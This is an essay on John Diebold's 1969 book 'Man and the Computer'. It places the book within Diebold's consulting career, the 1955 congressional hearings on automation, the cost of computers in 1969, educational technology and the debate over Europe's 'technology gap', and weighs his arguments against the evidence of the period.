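# John Diebold's "Man and the Computer" (1969): computers as a cause of social change

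## What is "Man and the Computer", and how was it received?

*Man and the Computer: Technology as an Agent of Social Change* is a short book of essays by John Diebold (1926–2005), an American management consultant who spent his career persuading companies and governments to use computers. Frederick A. Praeger published it in New York in 1969 as the second volume of Diebold's collected papers and speeches. Its five chapters cover the general effects of science and technology, schools, inequality between countries, the training of managers and the distant future. Diebold was already well known when it came out, mainly for his 1952 book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory*.

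### Diebold and his business

Diebold became interested in self-running machines during the Second World War. As a midshipman in the merchant marine, he watched his ship's anti-aircraft guns, whose controls could crudely correct their own errors. They used feedback, in which a machine's measured output corrects what it does next, as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. A few years later, at Harvard Business School, he led a team of eight that wrote a report with designs for a fully automatic factory making car pistons, according to SNAC's *John Diebold, 1926-2005*, a biography taken from the guide to his papers at Harvard. He also traveled to consult the mathematician John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. This work led to *Automation*, which was published a year after he graduated.

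Diebold popularized the word "automation", though he acknowledged that D. S. Harder, an executive at Ford, had used it earlier, as Sheila Beck's encyclopedia entry, *Diebold, John Theurer*, notes. He used the word broadly to mean designing work as a whole system that machines run and correct themselves, which goes further than handing single tasks to machines.

Few businesses wanted to hear this in 1951. The consulting firm that hired Diebold out of Harvard fired him three times for insisting that clients think about computers, according to his Associated Press obituary (2005). "I was too early," he said; no company had yet installed a computer for business use. In 1954 he set up his own firm, John Diebold & Associates, later the Diebold Group. Much of its early work was helping clients choose among the very few companies that could write programs for them. By the 1960s its clients included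 IBM, AT&T, Xerox, Lockheed, and the cities of New York and Chicago. Beck adds the Pentagon, California's state government, and the governments of Venezuela, Jordan, Nepal, Indonesia and the Philippines. One early success was a network for the Bowery Savings Bank in New York. From 1961 it updated accounts immediately after each deposit or withdrawal, so customers could bank at any branch.

By the time *Man and the Computer* appeared in 1969, Diebold was also a public figure. In 1955 he testified to Congress on automation and debated Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, over technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines. President Kennedy made him one of the leaders of the American delegation to a 1963 United Nations conference on science and technology for developing countries, and *Time* put him on its cover in 1965. In 1968 he founded the Diebold Institute for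 Public Policy Studies, a research body that promoted the use of new technology in public services.

By then Diebold earned money from the spread of computers in several ways. His firm sold advice on adopting them, and its clients included computer makers such as IBM and General Electric. In 1967 he started an investment company, John Diebold Inc., to finance computer leasing, and in 1968, according to SNAC, he founded Diebold Computer Leasing. A leasing company buys machines to rent out, so it depends on continued demand for them. Classified advertisements in the July 1969 issue of the trade magazine Computers and Automation illustrate how leasing compared with selling. One dealer asked $38,000 for a secondhand IBM 1401. Another firm at the same address offered a 1401 on a two-year lease at $1,700 a month, or $40,800 in all, and would still own the machine afterward.

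Readers should keep this in mind wherever Diebold urges faster adoption, especially where he plays down its cost or difficulty. But it is a poor reason to dismiss him, because he lost his job for recommending computers years before he had a leasing company or a client list to protect. His business grew out of that conviction.

### What computers cost and did in 1969

Computers were expensive, and customers normally rented them. The most common machine in the September 1969 census in Computers and Automation (1969) was the IBM System/360 Model 30, with 5,075 counted in the United States. It rented for an average of about $9,300 a month, or roughly $112,000 a year. A small laboratory machine, Digital Equipment's PDP-8/S, cost about $300 a month, while the Control Data 6600, among the most powerful in use, cost about $115,000 a month. Many of these numbers are estimates, since IBM and several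 of its rivals refused to confirm any. Even so, some often-repeated totals for the number of computers in the world appear too low. Beck gives about 100 in 1954 and some 25,000 by the end of the 1960s, but five IBM models alone add up to nearly 27,000 in the census.

Most of the machines did paperwork. The July issue's list of new installations includes banks processing deposits and loans, grocery wholesalers tracking stock and a Pepsi bottler running its payroll. First Western Bank in Los Angeles had bought two systems for $2 million to centralize all its data processing. The Canadian government had a $6 million system whose first big job was issuing every government check. Computers were also used for more than accounting. A Copenhagen hospital was starting to register patients by computer, and Bucknell University in Pennsylvania planned to share a $750,000 machine with two other colleges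 through remote terminals. Military budgets were much larger. In November Computers and Automation reported that the US Air Force was likely to order $750 million worth of computers by the end of the year, two thirds of it for a worldwide command and control system.

On June 23, 1969, IBM announced that it would start charging for much of the engineering help, customer training and programming that it had included with its machines at no extra charge, and it cut equipment prices by about 3%. Independent consulting firms like Diebold's had been competing with that free help, so they presumably stood to gain.

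People in the industry were also arguing about how computers affected society. The same July issue of Computers and Automation has an article by James M. Gavin on how computer specialists might help solve social problems, and an item on a bill to prevent the misuse of personal information held on computers. The magazine's readers would not have found Diebold's subtitle, "Technology as an Agent of Social Change", odd.

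### The five chapters and where they came from

The book has 157 pages, including three pages of selected readings at the end, and its five chapters average about thirty pages each. The first, "The profound impact of science and technology", is the most general.

The second, "Educational technology and business responsibility", combines two of Diebold's interests, new machines and the duties of companies. Educational technology then included computer-assisted instruction, in which a computer presents material, checks the answers and chooses what comes next.

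The third chapter, "International disparities", appeared during a transatlantic argument about the "technology gap", the 1960s name for American firms' lead over European ones in advanced industries. Diebold also wrote a separate essay on the gap. Ted Schoeters, who reported from Britain for Computers and Automation, pointed out that the American company NCR had needed $150 million to bring two computers from its new range to market. He was amazed that any European businessman could contemplate a much bigger range on a tiny budget.

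The fourth chapter, "The training of managers", concerns the people who bought Diebold's advice. Many of them knew very little about computers. In July 1969 Edmund Berkeley, the editor of Computers and Automation, complained that a top manager could still be entirely ignorant of the subject. He repeated the story of a publishing executive who almost boasted that all he knew about his organization's four computers was that "one was blue, two were coral ...". The last chapter, "The long-term questions", discusses the more distant future.

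No free full text of the book seems to be online. Readers without a library copy can see only its contents list, and have to gather Diebold's arguments on these subjects from his separately published essays and testimony.

Praeger published *Man and the Computer* in 1969 as the second volume of Diebold's collected papers and speeches. The first, *Beyond Automation*, had come out with McGraw-Hill in 1964 with a foreword by the management writer Peter Drucker. In 1970 Praeger reissued it and added a third volume, *Business Decisions and Technological Change*. Six more followed from other publishers, the last in 1998. The series description, "papers and speeches", implies that the chapters of the 1969 book began as talks or articles, but the library record gives no earlier date or occasion for any of them. Diebold's opinions are therefore hard to date, since a chapter printed in 1969 could preserve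 what he told an audience several years before. His papers at Harvard's Baker Library are the obvious place to look for the original dates.

Diebold's book is easy to confuse with the mathematician John Kemeny's *Man and the Computer*, which Scribner published in 1972. The two share a main title and are almost the same length, Kemeny's at 151 pages. Kemeny's book has a computing classification, while Texas A&M University catalogs Diebold's under HM221, a Library of Congress sociology number.

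### Reviews and later reputation

No review of the book from 1969 to 1971 has turned up. The review columns in *Computers and Automation* (July and September 1969) and *Management Science* (October 1969), which might have covered it, do not mention it.

Three issues are weak evidence that the book was neglected. The catalogs give only a year of publication, so the book may have come out after some or all of these issues went to press. Computers and Automation listed books that had "come to our attention" and invited publishers to send review copies, so the book's absence might mean only that Praeger didn't send one. Books could also appear in the magazine long after publication. Its September column, mostly on technical works about time-sharing, radio and control theory, included Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, then seven years old. Libraries class Diebold's book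 as sociology, so journals for librarians, sociologists and general readers are as likely to have reviewed it, and some may well have done so.

The absence of a review in *Management Science* is a little more telling, because the journal did review books of this kind. David W. Miller, who edited the section, gave more than a page of *Book Reviews* (1969) to Drucker's *The Age of Discontinuity*, another 1969 book about new technologies, the world economy and a knowledge-based society. Miller summarized Drucker's case at length and warmly recommended the book for its insights. Management readers who wanted a broad view of technology and society in 1969 therefore had a prominent alternative to Diebold's essays, written by the man who had introduced Diebold's previous collection.

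Diebold himself was highly regarded at the time. Harvard Business School held a series of John Diebold lectures from 1968 to 1970, which Ewing (1970) edited as the volume *Technological Change and Management*. A named lecture series can owe as much to a donation as to esteem, but this one shows that business educators closely linked his name with the subject.

The obituaries of December 2005 focus on one of Diebold's books, *Automation* (1952). The Associated Press called it influential and noted that publishers had reissued it on its 30th and 40th anniversaries, but did not mention *Man and the Computer*. Fox News' *Tech consultant John Diebold dies at 79* uses almost the same words, so it hardly counts as a separate judgment. UPI's *He coined the word "automation"* (2005) also centers on the 1952 book, and its headline gives Diebold credit for the word that he himself had shared with Harder.

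Longer reference works also omit the 1969 book. The unsigned obituary notice *Diebold, John 1926–2005* calls *Automation* prophetic and names five other books, all from the 1980s or 1990. Beck names three others, including *Beyond Automation*, and mentions in passing that Praeger published some of Diebold's papers. They may omit the 1969 book partly because it is a collection of papers, which rarely gets as much attention as a work written as a whole. However, Beck does list *Beyond Automation*, which was also a collection.

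Besides *Automation*, these accounts mostly mention Diebold's ideas about equipment. Beck recalls that in 1963 Diebold described to newspaper editors the keyboards and editing screens that would replace typewriters, and that in 1968 he proposed a national system of electronic payments to Chase Manhattan Bank. The IT History Society singles out his support for automated teller machines in the same year, and the unsigned notice credits him with predicting refrigerators that could order groceries. Forecasts about devices are easier to check and to quote in an obituary than the 1969 book's views on subjects such as what companies owe to schools or why some countries fall behind others.

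## How does the book differ from Diebold's earlier writing on automatic factories?

In 1952 Diebold wrote about how to build a factory that could run itself, but by 1969 he was writing about what technology does to a whole society. His subtitles went from "The Advent of the Automatic Factory" in 1952 to "Managerial Problems of an Exploding Technology" in 1964 and "Technology as an Agent of Social Change" in 1969. Texas A&M University files the 1952 book under mechanical engineering and the 1969 book under sociology.

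Diebold had considered the social questions before 1969, though. He had testified to Congress about automation as early as 1955, and his account of how an invention changes society may go back to his first book.

### The automatic factory

Diebold's *Automation, the advent of the automatic factory* (1952) grew out of his student team's report at Harvard, "Making the Automatic Factory a Reality". The students wanted to know whether manufacturers of separate objects, such as pistons, could copy the automatic methods of oil refineries. BusinessWeek devoted five pages to the report in *How a Robot Factory Would Work* (1951).

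Refineries were easier to automate because oil flows through pipes without stopping, so instruments can measure its temperature or pressure and adjust a valve. To make a piston, machines must grip a piece of metal, cut it, measure it and pass it on. The students concluded that this kind of work was difficult to automate because machines were not flexible enough to perform a group of different operations, and because some product designs did not suit automatic production.

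Feedback solves part of the problem. Suppose a cutting tool wears down and makes each piston slightly too wide. On an ordinary machine, a worker notices and resets the tool. With feedback, a sensor measures the piston and sends the error back to the cutting machine, which moves the tool to compensate. Earlier machines had replaced the worker's physical work, and this one also replaces some of his monitoring. But feedback doesn't help a machine that cannot pick up the part, so the manufacturer has to change the part's shape or find another way to make it. This helps explain why Diebold wanted companies to rethink their products and processes, and not just buy faster machines for the old ones.

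Diebold was already looking beyond the factory floor in 1952, when most people who had heard of computers associated them with advanced research and engineering. Zócalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder* credits his 1952 book with introducing the idea that a computer could "handle" information, which made it useful to an ordinary business.

Offices proved more promising for computers than factories. An essay in The New York Review of Books of August 26, 1965 collected evidence of how little factories had changed. Charles Silberman had reported in *Fortune* that no major American industry had a fully automated process, ten years after computers came into use. The Department of Labor had studied 36 large industries that employed almost half of all civilian workers. It saw no likelihood of computers in 16 of them over the next decade, and expected another six to use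 them only in their offices. The other 14 might use computers to control production, but eight of those were industries such as oil refining that were already highly mechanized. Thirteen years after Diebold's book, the automatic factory was still mostly limited to the kind of plant his team had started from.

### Diebold and Reuther before Congress

Congress first held hearings on automation in October 1955. Over nine days, a subcommittee under Wright Patman of Texas heard more than twenty witnesses, including Diebold, Reuther and the president of General Electric.

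Reuther, then head of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, described an automatic engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He expected electronic controls to run entire plants and offices one day. Time's *AUTOMATION* reported his warning that the country could drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression" unless the government started planning.

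The next day Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, told a business meeting in Pennsylvania that such fears were "just plain silly". Telephone companies had been installing dial phones, he said, yet the number of operators had risen by 79% between 1940 and 1950. Manufacturing employment had risen by 73% in fifteen years, while the population had grown by only 22%.

Both men could be right about their own figures. Reuther's line needed 65% fewer workers to do the same job. If car buyers want no more engines than before, 76 people have to find other work, but if demand almost triples, the company needs all of them. His example gives no information about demand. Fairless's totals do reflect demand, but they don't show the people who lost out, and part of the increase was recovery from the Depression, which was still incomplete in the United States when his count began in 1940.

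The subcommittee took those people seriously. Its findings, published in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), mention testimony that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana. Diesel locomotives had helped cause lasting unemployment in the railroad town of Altoona, Pennsylvania. The subcommittee worried most about middle-aged workers, whose skills could suddenly become obsolete. It wanted companies to treat retraining as a cost of automation and pay for it out of the savings. It also asked for a better public employment service and better statistics on which occupations were growing or shrinking. But it saw no need for a broad new economic law, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to pursuing high employment.

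No witness opposed automation, so Diebold and Reuther at least agreed that it should go ahead. Reuther was also less of an alarmist than his testimony suggests. Economists at the time were divided between "expansionists", who blamed unemployment on weak demand, and "structuralists", who mainly blamed automation. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) places Reuther between the two. He pushed employers for a guaranteed annual wage, under which a company saves less by replacing workers with machines because it has to pay them for the year anyway.

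The hearings also broadened the meaning of "automation". One witness defined it narrowly, as the automatic handling of parts between stages of production. The subcommittee thought a more precise definition would emphasize feedback, as Diebold did, but it chose to use the word for rapid technological progress in general, including computers and printed circuits. Its 1955 report, which discusses even atomic energy and weather forecasting, already covered much of the subject of Diebold's 1969 subtitle.

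### A "program for action"

Diebold had moved on from factory design well before 1969. He returned to Congress in 1960 with a much longer statement, which fills pages 79 to 145 of *New Views on Automation*, a volume of papers that the same joint committee published. In June 1964 he wrote to a Senate subcommittee that was considering a national commission on automation, and the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* includes his letter. In 1966 he contributed a chapter to *The Social Impact of Cybernetics*.

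*Beyond Automation*, his 1964 collection, brought together several years of these statements and speeches. The New York Review essay ends with short notices of recent books and treats this one harshly: "216 overblown pages for $7.50? A disgrace." To illustrate the book's faults, it quotes Diebold's recommendation, in a section headed "A Program for Action", that New York State sponsor detailed studies of the "human and economic consequences of automation" in the state.

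Diebold promises action and then asks for more research, which a reviewer could understandably find feeble. But in the same essay he complains that people argue about automation from striking examples, and that nobody has defined technological change, let alone measured it. Detailed studies of a whole state would have been one way to get better evidence. The 1955 subcommittee had asked for better statistics for much the same reason.

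The essay's more serious criticism is that the "accelerated pace" of technology, which it identifies as a theme of Diebold's book, is impossible to prove. Output per hour of work, the best available measure, had grown by about 2% a year between 1909 and 1947 and by about 3% a year since the war. This appears to be a marked acceleration, but the largest gains were on farms, where output per hour rose by 5.7% a year between 1947 and 1959 as surplus workers left for factory jobs. In manufacturing, where automation should have shown up first, it rose by only 2.5% a year after the war.

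These numbers make a dramatic acceleration unlikely, but they are weaker evidence than the essay suggests. The essay compares postwar manufacturing with the whole private economy before the war, which doesn't show whether manufacturing itself had sped up. Output per hour also lags behind invention, because a company can spend years learning to use a computer before its productivity improves. The subcommittee gave a similar warning in 1955, that the effects of new research and investment would take years to appear. Diebold could therefore have been right that new machines were arriving faster, although the productivity figures did not yet support him.

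On jobs, the essay agrees with the expansionists. The American economy grew by 3.8% a year from 1947 to 1957 but by only 3.1% a year over the next five years, while the labor force kept growing. That slowdown was enough to explain the rise in unemployment without blaming machines. The federal government was a useful test because it used computers heavily. A survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced only 1,628 of them over three years. The agencies reassigned 77% of these people at the same level, and no more than 2% lost their jobs. The essay acknowledges that the government was expanding at the time. A shrinking employer would have had fewer places to move people to.

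Later events supported this view. Unemployment fell to about 3.5% in 1969, even though companies were installing computers faster than ever. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the fall, much as the essay had predicted with the question of whether anyone believed unemployment would survive another war like Korea.

The evidence on today's AI is also mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence in 2026 that AI had substantially cut hiring.

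### The three phases of innovation

Diebold's most general idea about technology is that every important innovation brings change in three phases. At first "we simply do better what we did yesterday", then the tasks themselves change, and finally society changes as a result.

It is unclear when Diebold first described these phases. One later account attributes them to his "classic work on automation", which probably means the 1952 book, though he may have worked them out in a later edition or essay. The date matters for judging how original the 1969 book is. If the phases come from 1952, "Technology as an Agent of Social Change" restates under a new title an idea he had held for seventeen years.

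His firm's network for the Bowery Savings Bank, then the largest savings bank in the country, illustrates these phases. Updating accounts immediately was the old task done better. Letting tellers serve customers from any branch changed the tellers' job and the purpose of a branch, which no longer needed its own set of customers. The third phase, in which people could begin to think of their bank as a service available in many places rather than a particular building, took longer. Cash machines and electronic payments took this further by letting people use their money without visiting a teller.

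The example also shows a weakness in the scheme. The Bowery's managers chose to let customers use any branch; the computer didn't force them to. State law also affected how many branches a savings bank could open. Other banks could have bought similar equipment and stopped at the first phase. The three phases are a helpful reminder that an invention's largest effects may come late and in unexpected places, but they are incomplete as a law of how societies change because they leave out the people who decide what to do with the invention.

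### What was new in 1969?

None of the 1969 book's five chapter titles mentions factories, automation or unemployment. The book may still cover these subjects, and the first chapter in particular could include all three, but it isn't organized around them, whereas the 1952 book was organized around the automatic factory. With unemployment so low, a book about machines taking jobs would also have seemed less urgent in 1969 than in 1955 or 1960.

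The subjects that replaced them were not entirely new either. A threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers most disturbed the 1955 subcommittee, which called for a major expansion of secondary and higher education. It also heard that some plants in Western Europe were more automatic than any in the United States. Education and differences between countries each have a chapter in the 1969 book, and the chapter on training managers continues the main subject of the 1964 collection. The 1969 book therefore seems most distinctive in its framing. Diebold presents these topics together as effects of technology, whereas earlier they had been side issues in an argument about automation.

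Planning for change was also an old theme. In 1955 the subcommittee said that public policy should look at least three to five years ahead, and it promised to review the effects of technology regularly. In requesting studies in New York State, Diebold likewise assumed that officials can prepare for a new technology if they learn early enough what it will do.

### Who chooses the goals?

Critics soon attacked that premise. Their main target was Harvard's Program on Technology and Society, a research project under the philosopher Emmanuel Mesthene. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, discussing Mesthene's short book *Technological change* (1970), objected that he "assumes a general agreement about social goals". Mesthene described the drawbacks and benefits of new technology and asked how institutions should adapt. The reviewer thought this skipped the important political question of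 what kind of society people wanted. Mesthene had even explained the student protests of the 1960s as a failure to instill society's values in the young, and did not seem to consider that the students understood those values and rejected them.

The debate over working hours illustrates this objection. If machines let people produce more in an hour, a country can have more goods or more free time. At the 1955 hearings, most business witnesses expected people to choose the goods, while union witnesses were more inclined to expect a shorter week. The unions also disagreed among themselves. The main federation, the AFL-CIO, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, but Reuther was unenthusiastic because he doubted that Americans would use the leisure "intelligently", according to The American Interest. The subcommittee added that poorer Americans had a claim to higher incomes before workers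 in favored industries took longer weekends. Studies can estimate the cost of each option, but people would still have to decide how much free time is worth and who should get it first.

Diebold's proposals are open to the same criticism, though less so than Mesthene's book. A union and an employer who want opposite things can both use a study of who loses work when a factory automates, and they can hardly bargain sensibly without one. Such a study becomes a problem when the people running it also choose what counts as a harm, or when officials treat its findings as enough to decide what to do. An explicit goal does not guarantee success either. The same review discusses a Czechoslovak research group under Radovan Richta, which had a clear ideal of a future socialist society. Richta still expected technology to bring that society about more or less by itself, and then Soviet-led troops occupied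 his country in August 1968.

The review came out after *Man and the Computer*, so Diebold could not have answered it there. His proposal for New York implies a partial answer, since it has an elected government commission the studies. Voters who dislike the goals behind the research can at least replace the people who ordered it. Companies are a harder case because their managers also decide how to use new technology, but most of the people affected have no vote in choosing them.

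## What does the book say about schools, managers and differences between countries?

Diebold's views on differences between countries are the easiest to follow, because he published a long essay about the technology gap in January 1968. That essay also discusses managers in some detail and education briefly. The book's contents list gives the title of the chapter on schools, "Educational technology and business responsibility", but not his proposals.

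### Schools and their suppliers

Computer-assisted instruction was fashionable in the 1960s. Students worked through lessons at a typewriter or screen connected to a computer. *Educational Technology in the 1960s*, an online history, describes two ways of writing these lessons. The psychologist Norman Crowder tested students after each lesson and sent those who made mistakes back to earlier material or gave them extra explanation. B. F. Skinner, the behaviorist, broke a subject into tiny steps, each followed by a question that students were unlikely to get wrong. If students missed more than 5% of the questions, the authors revised the program. Like Diebold's automatic factory, both methods use feedback, in this case from students' wrong answers.

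The earliest teaching systems had only one or two terminals. In 1961 the System Development Corporation, a software developer, built one that ran dozens of terminals and let the teacher watch any student's work from a console. Time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, then made remote teaching possible. In 1966 the National Science Foundation funded a shared computer that let students at three North Carolina universities dial in and choose lessons in several subjects.

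Much electronic teaching was less ambitious. Oklahoma Christian College gave each of its 652 students a booth connected to a computer, but the computer only linked the booth to one of 46 tape players. Students could hear a political science lecture on demand, but the computer couldn't check whether they had understood it.

Diebold probably linked education to business because electronics companies were rushing into the field. Americans spent $40 billion on formal education in 1966, up from $18 billion in 1955. The federal government was putting $1 billion a year into educational innovation, a fifth of it for equipment. Experts estimated the market for educational technology at about $500 million a year and expected it to reach $5 billion or $10 billion within a decade. IBM, General Electric, Xerox, RCA and most of their competitors started making products for classrooms. Some of their executives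 were condescending about education. One told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the aircraft industry would go out of business in two years if it changed as slowly as education did.

In the 1968 essay, Diebold suggested that companies pay for professorships, research facilities and scholarships, and perhaps sign contracts with universities and individual students. He was writing about European universities, so this is only indirect evidence of what he wanted for American schools. This would give companies a much larger role than selling machines. But a company that pays for a school's experts and also sells the school equipment has a reason to recommend equipment the school doesn't need. IBM and General Electric, both clients of Diebold's, were among the companies selling equipment.

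Anthony Oettinger and Sema Marks attacked the optimism of the period in *Run, Computer, Run* (1969). They argued that enthusiasts had underestimated the cost of the machines, their unreliability and the training teachers would need.

A rough calculation supports them on cost. IBM's most common computer rented for about $112,000 a year in 1969. If a thousand pupils had shared one, the rent alone would have been $112 each, almost a quarter of the $478 that public schools spent per pupil in 1964–65. Schools would also have needed terminals, telephone lines and lessons, and Skinner's cycle of testing and revising made lessons expensive to write. Sharing a computer among more schools would have lowered the rent for each but made breakdowns worse, because when the central machine failed, every terminal stopped and every teacher needed another lesson ready.

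### Europe and the "technology gap"

European governments had worried about American technology for several years before Diebold wrote about it. In late 1964 President Charles de Gaulle of France circulated a study warning that Western Europe risked economic and political subjugation by the United States, as the political scientist Robert Gilpin recounts in *European disunion and the technology gap* (1968). Time's *The Technology Gap* (1967) followed an imaginary Frankfurt businessman through a day of American products, from his Gillette razor blade to the Yale & Towne lock on his door. American-owned firms did at most about 5% of the business in any European country, but they sold three quarters of the computers.

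*Amerika im technetronischen Zeitalter* by Brzezinski and Diebold (1968), a magazine issue, contains the full German text of Diebold's essay "Is the Gap Technological?" and an essay by the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski. The German editors seem to have swapped the original sources of the two essays. *Foreign Affairs* published Diebold's in January 1968, and the London monthly *Encounter* published Brzezinski's.

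Diebold may have reprinted the essay in the book as "International disparities", but the library record isn't enough to confirm this. The essay is about 5,000 words long in German, which would fill only a little more than half of an average chapter, so the chapter probably includes other material. It may well discuss poor countries, since Diebold had helped lead the American delegation to the 1963 United Nations conference on their development.

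Diebold argues in the essay that Europe was short of good management, capital for risky ventures and open markets, but not of inventions. He accepts that Americans spent far more on research and development, about $23 billion a year against $9 billion in Europe, but points out that most of the American money went into weapons and space, which helped ordinary products only indirectly. Time magazine put American spending at four times Europe's, whereas Diebold's figures make it about two and a half times, but his point about weapons and space applies either way.

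He also listed European inventions that Americans had profited from, including the swing-wing aircraft, holography and most of the key inventions behind copying machines. He included the hovercraft, although Time reported in 1967 that the British were still ahead in it.

Diebold's most persuasive example concerns machine tools that follow instructions on magnetic tape. European firms, mainly British ones, developed excellent controls for these tools, but they aimed for very high precision and charged high prices. An American company asked what its customers needed and found that they could accept much larger errors. It therefore used a cheaper technique, sold a cheaper system and took most of the European market from local suppliers with better technology.

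Diebold doesn't name the companies, which makes the story hard to check. However, the economist Richard Nelson's *The Technology Gap* (1967) also lists high-precision machine tools among the fields in which Americans lagged, so at least the European technical lead seems real. It is unclear how typical the story is. Diebold is arguing from a striking example, which he had criticized others for doing in debates about automation in *Beyond Automation*.

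Two of his other cases are the computer makers Machines Bull, in France, and ICT, in Britain. He blames Machines Bull's troubles on managers who ignored their competitors and misjudged their market. He says ICT's weak managers failed to coordinate the companies that had merged to form it. But ICT was also short of money. According to Time, it held the development cost of its 1900 series to $20 million by using older components, and even that almost wiped out its profits for more than a year. Better managers might have spent the $20 million more wisely, but they would still have had much less than IBM.

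The patent figures fit his argument less well. In Belgium, France, West Germany and Sweden, the number of patents granted to each country's own citizens fell from 42,616 in 1951 to 28,085 in 1965. Over the same period it rose from 39,606 to 50,332 in the United States and from 4,350 to 17,797 in Japan. Diebold concluded that invention was slowing in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that invention was not Europe's problem. He partly blamed Europe's incompatible patent systems, which made it expensive to protect an invention abroad. The starting year may exaggerate the fall, because West Germany's patent office had reopened only in 1949 and its 1951 total could include a backlog from the war years.

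American investment in Europe supports Diebold better. It grew from $1.7 billion at the start of 1951 to $13.9 billion at the end of 1965, and more of it was outside the six-country Common Market than inside. American companies therefore did well on the same divided continent that European companies complained about. This suggests that the obstacle of Europe's borders could be overcome, though the Americans had the advantage of a huge home market that had already paid for much of their research.

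Diebold also thought Europeans exaggerated how unusual their position was. He wrote that more trained people moved from the Midwest to California, Massachusetts and New York than came to the United States from all other countries. Politicians in Illinois and Indiana made the same complaints as politicians in Italy.

### What he wanted Europe and America to do

Diebold had four proposals for Europe:

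- Governments should set technological priorities together. Britain, France and West Germany planned to give their own computer makers $500 million over five years, which he considered too little and too divided.
- They should harmonize their company, tax, patent and social security laws so that firms could merge across borders. In 1964 the United States had 55 companies with sales above $1 billion, three times as many as Europe.
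- They should speed up the reform of schools and universities.
- Governments and companies should recruit American experts to improve communications, train managers and turn research into products.

Diebold wanted the United States to offer its companies tax incentives to do more research in Europe, to help train European managers, and to encourage Europeans to invest in American businesses. He also called for a review of the Export Control Act of 1949, because arbitrary decisions under it had made America an unreliable supplier of machinery. He rejected a new Marshall Plan because he thought Europe had been a serious competitor for more than ten years and would resent any American conditions.

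Nelson agreed with Diebold that the gap was real and that military research explained little of it, but he thought the gap was about a century old. In 1899 machinery, chemicals and vehicles made up about a third of American manufactured exports, compared with about a fifth of Germany's and Britain's. In 1897 the Austrian foreign minister was urging Europeans to unite against "disastrous competition" from overseas. The big American lead in research spending came only after the Second World War, so it cannot have created the gap.

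This evidence supports Diebold's claim that research spending was not the main problem, but it casts doubt on his own explanation. Mistakes at Bull and ICT in the 1960s can't explain an American lead that began in the nineteenth century. Nelson emphasized three older advantages: strong competition, widespread practical education and a large home market. Diebold mentions all three, but poor management may be partly a result of their absence, since a company that faces little competition can survive bad managers for a long time.

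The two also differ on government money. In a later paper, *Big Technology, the Technology Gap, and a Dangerous Policy Pitfall* (1968), Nelson warned that Europeans might waste considerable resources by copying America's huge research programs. He argued that a government that backs particular companies can't be indifferent to whether they fail, and so weakens the competition that drives progress. Diebold saw the same danger and criticized European firms for trying to grow so large that their governments could not let them collapse. Yet he wanted governments to spend well over $500 million on computers. Spending it jointly would avoid some duplication, but governments would still care whether the companies they backed failed.

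Gilpin also saw the gap as a question of political power. In *France in the Age of the Scientific State* (1968), he suggested that western European nations could become steadily weaker in international affairs if they did not form a common administration for science policy. Better managers could make a European company profitable and still leave it dependent on American parts. For example, when France tried to sell Caravelle jets to China, an American law against trading with the enemy blocked the sale because the planes contained so much American electronic equipment.

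Diebold's proposal to review the export law partly addresses this, but the US government would still decide, and a later one could tighten the rules again. Nelson understood why Europeans might pay a lot to avoid that. A country that can build its own computers, even expensive ones, can bargain harder when it buys American ones. Diebold is better at explaining why European companies lost customers than why their governments cared so much.

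### Training managers

If management was Europe's main weakness, better training was an obvious remedy. In his 1968 essay, Diebold described a manager's central tasks as turning inventions into products that people need, finding and judging markets, planning products and production, and training, promoting and rewarding staff. None of these requires a manager to write a computer program, but Diebold wanted companies to listen to people with technical knowledge. He wrote that European scientists and engineers struggled to get a hearing from their managers and had much less chance than their American counterparts of becoming managers themselves.

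He blamed this partly on outdated education and rigid class divisions. Time reported that only 8% of college-age Germans entered university, compared with nearly 40% of Americans, and that European companies habitually chose top managers for their social qualifications.

Diebold's remedies were exchanges of professors, American businesspeople teaching in Europe and new training programs set up with American help. His firm was bringing six employees from its European subsidiaries to the United States for training that year. He stood to gain if Europeans decided they needed American management advice.

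He also estimated that by 1970 Europe would need another 50,000 programmers and 25,000 systems analysts, the people who work out what a company needs a computer to do. These were increases of 140% and 270% over 1966, which implies that Europe then had about 36,000 programmers and 9,000 analysts. The larger percentage increase for analysts fits his view that deciding how to use the machines was the harder problem.

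Training could solve only part of the problem Diebold described. European firms rarely dismissed managers, and they blamed people whose innovations failed but not people who never tried any, so even a well-trained manager would have good reason to avoid risks. Diebold recognized this and wanted managers and scientists to own shares in the businesses they worked for.

Others had blamed management before Diebold. Time had written of "a management and money gap" a year earlier, and The Spectator (1967) called a "management gap" Britain's most serious problem. As evidence, it cited a conference at which government laboratories offered their discoveries to industry. Only 120 of the 210 delegates came from industry, and half of those came from fifteen companies.

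This diagnosis is hard to trust because bad management is easy to identify after a company has failed. Testing it would require comparing companies with similar money and markets but different managers. American subsidiaries in Europe and their local competitors come fairly close, since they operated under the same laws. Diebold reports that the subsidiaries' sales had grown three times as fast as the European economy over eight years. But the subsidiaries also had their parent companies' money and research, so their success can't be credited to management alone.

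Japan is a better example for Diebold. He thought Japanese companies had succeeded largely by adapting American management methods, and Nelson notes that Japan learned American technology quickly while deliberately keeping out American-owned companies. So a country could apparently catch up without American owners, though neither Diebold nor Nelson shows how much of Japan's success came from its managers.

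European companies also had reasons not to copy American managers too closely. In 1975 The Spectator's *Catching up* looked back at the rivalry and concluded that being large had often not made companies successful. It also argued that Europe's "more humane" management traditions had coped better than the "ruthless" American approach when labor conflicts broke out across Western Europe from 1968, the year Diebold's essay appeared.
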